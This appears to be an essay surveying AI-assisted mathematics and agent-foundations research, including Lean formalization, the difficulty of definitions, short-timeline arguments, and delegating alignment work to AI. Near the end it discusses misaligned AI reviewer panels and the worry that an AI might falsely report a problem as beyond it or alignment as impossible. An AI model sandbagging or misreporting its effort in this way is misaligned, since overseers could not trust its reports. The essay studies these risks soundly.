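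A Resolution researcher first worked with AI agents on a short, human-readable plan and a 112-page version divided into small steps. An orchestrating agent then assigned the steps to other agents, some of which did the mathematics while others wrote it in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, or kept the work on track. In about a week, the agents produced around 600,000 lines of Lean at an estimated computing cost of $135,000. Resolution has since used this library to extend parts of singular learning theory. Resolution's goal is to shape how models learn, which it calls patterning.

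The detailed plan followed published proofs closely, so the project shows how easy it has become to turn known mathematics into checked code, but not that AI can find the concepts a theory needs. Also, singular learning theory is about how networks learn and deals little with goals or choices. Still, a program like Kosoy's, which has more ready-made problems than researchers, could probably use the same method.

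### Are definitions the hard part?

Two researchers who work together on agent foundations reported much smaller gains in 2026. They tried giving a language model a task about once a day, and found it most useful as a better search engine for known facts that bore on their problem. Models sometimes completed a technical proof by combining several such facts, and greatly sped up the pair's programming. For novel theory, the pair found the models almost always useless, because they produced sentences that sounded relevant but made no sense. They based this assessment on models older than Claude Fable, which they had not finished testing.

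Many people would explain the difference by saying that proofs are now easier to produce than good definitions. David Bessis (2026) supports this in *The fall of the theorem economy* with his own experience as a mathematician. One of his best theorems took only a few pages to prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding definitions that made it easy to state. He later used one of those definitions to settle a well-known conjecture, and he credits the definitions more than the proof. Tolmach and Klaus reached a similar view about software.

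There is good evidence against a strict division, though. OpenAI's October results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about puzzles where each rule links two unknowns so that the value of one determines the other. The conjecture is that distinguishing puzzles where nearly all the rules can hold at once from those where almost none can is as hard as solving the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. Experts had often used the "long code" to study such questions. It describes a number from 1 to *n* by the answers to all 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible yes-or-no questions about it. According to Aaronson, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, found that the AI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code".

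So AI can invent concepts as well as use them. But this code was meant to make a particular proof work, and a computer could check whether it did. Nobody has an equally clear test for a definition of "agent" or "deception".

Researchers have partial tests for definitions, such as the 17 properties that Garrabrant and colleagues collected and Altair's examples of optimization. An AI could check thousands of candidate definitions against lists like these. RESI has a related plan to use AI to look for weaknesses in definitions that people propose. This could make the search for definitions much faster, but Goodhart's law would apply to the list, because a search that strong might find a definition that has every listed property and still fails to capture the intended concept.

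In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Mark Braverman (2026) argues that people must still decide which mathematics is worth doing, because a machine can't decide what matters to them. This is persuasive for pure mathematics, where most theorems have no direct practical application. In alignment, the choice depends on facts as well as values. Whether a definition of deception covers the behavior that would hurt people is a factual question, and an AI might answer it better than we could.

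If the purpose is deconfusion, people would still need to understand the answer. On the day after OpenAI's release, Aaronson wrote that humans apparently understood almost none of the proofs. In December, in *Resolutions*, Bhargav Bhatt and János Kollár (2026) posted an anonymous sender's proof of another version of the resolution of singularities. The proof is 4.5 million lines of Lean and took several days to compile. They also posted explanations that a language model had written from the code, but did not guarantee that these were correct. A proof like this could support a safety guarantee if people understood the statement it proved, but it would do little to clear up anyone's confusion about agents.

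### Short timelines and unfinished theory

The usual argument against starting long theoretical projects now is that powerful AI may arrive first. If it is three years away and a theory takes thirty to develop, theorists would do more good working on monitoring, interpretability or policy.

Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, replied that people don't have to finish the theory themselves. Early AIs that can do research could continue it, and people could use even a very incomplete agenda to direct them. Without such agendas, people would have to rely much more on the AIs' judgment about which directions are promising. Nesov thought this applied particularly to agent foundations and decision theory, since interpretability is more likely to be useful soon anyway.

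Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) suggests a way to weigh the two. For each possible arrival date, multiply its probability by how much good the work would do in that case, and add the results. Suppose short timelines have an 80% chance, and a theory that people finish in time is worth 1. If an unfinished theory is worth nothing, starting one is worth 0.2. Charbel-Raphaël, who commented on Nesov's post, guessed that short timelines make such work about a tenth as useful. On that estimate the total is

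$$0.2\times1+0.8\times0.1=0.28$$

If the unfinished theory kept half its value, the total would be 0.6. These probabilities are invented, but they show that Nesov's reply can be correct and change the answer only slightly. Charbel-Raphaël also worried that a mistaken agenda could mislead the AIs that inherit it, and that theorists have an obvious motive to believe Nesov.

Another commenter, Nikola Jurkovic, pointed out that someone has to choose to spend computing power on the unfinished agenda. If the leaders of AI companies don't respect it, their AI researchers may never work on it, so theorists should care more about credibility and a widely accepted case for their work. That would be a practical reason to want courses and a journal. Wentworth disagreed, expecting outside researchers to have access to nearly the best models. Resolution's week of work supports Wentworth so far. Others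 replied that the companies might keep their strongest models or most of their computing power for themselves, and that a 90-day lead could become very large if progress sped up.

Theorists also disagree about whether such work can succeed. *Transcript* (2026), by gustaf, covers an August debate at the ILIAD conference between Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist. Yudkowsky thought today's institutions could not align superhuman AI, and Irving strongly disagreed.

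### Can people delegate what MIRI said they couldn't?

Nesov's plan seems to conflict with how MIRI chose its critical problems. MIRI selected problems that nobody could safely hand to a machine, so if it chose correctly, they are the worst ones to delegate.

MIRI gave two reasons for calling logical uncertainty critical. One was that an AI would need to be able to handle logical uncertainty before it could study it. That reason is now much weaker, because today's models can handle it to some extent. An AI searching for a long proof has to judge which unproved steps are likely to be true, and developers trained it to do that without using logical induction.

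The other reason was that people who hadn't solved the problem couldn't tell whether the AI's answer was right. This no longer applies to a proof in Lean, because a small, trusted program can check it even if the AI that wrote it is untrustworthy, but it still applies to definitions. A sensible division would be for people to choose and defend the definitions and for AI to do most of the proving. Nesov's plan would then conflict with the filter only where people also hand over the choice of definitions. One commenter on the post similarly concluded that, with little time left, the priority is to find ways to verify an approach before handing it over.

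Other AIs could help with the checking. A paper under review at Alignment Journal, *Delegating Authorization to Misaligned Agents*, gives conditions under which a panel of AI reviewers protects a person even if no single reviewer shares that person's goals. Let Δ*U* be how much a proposal improves things for the person, and Δ*U<sub>i</sub>* how much it improves them for reviewer *i*. If the panel has to be unanimous, it is enough that

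$$\Delta U=\sum_i c_i\,\Delta U_i+r,\qquad c_i\ge0,\quad r\ge0$$

Suppose a person cares about safety and usefulness, one reviewer cares only about safety, and another cares only about usefulness. Any proposal that helps both reviewers must also help the person. But if the person also cares about privacy and neither reviewer does, the reviewers can approve a proposal that harms the person. To rely on the reviewers, the person therefore has to know a good deal about the reviewers' goals and the person's own, which is much of what alignment researchers are trying to find out.

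Josh Snider's *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (2026) is more optimistic. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, and Snider takes this as a sign that AI can do superhuman research while remaining trustworthy enough to work unsupervised for weeks. The result is encouraging evidence of AI's diligence, but the problem had an exact statement and a proof that a computer could check.

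Snider also doubts that Alpöge would have known any better if Claude had said the problem was beyond it. No proof checker would fix that weakness in delegation. A commenter expects that a superhuman alignment researcher would report that robust alignment doesn't exist. Its readers could not easily tell whether that report was correct or reflected a lack of effort. They could ask for a proof of impossibility and check it in Lean, but they would still have to decide whether its definition of alignment was right.
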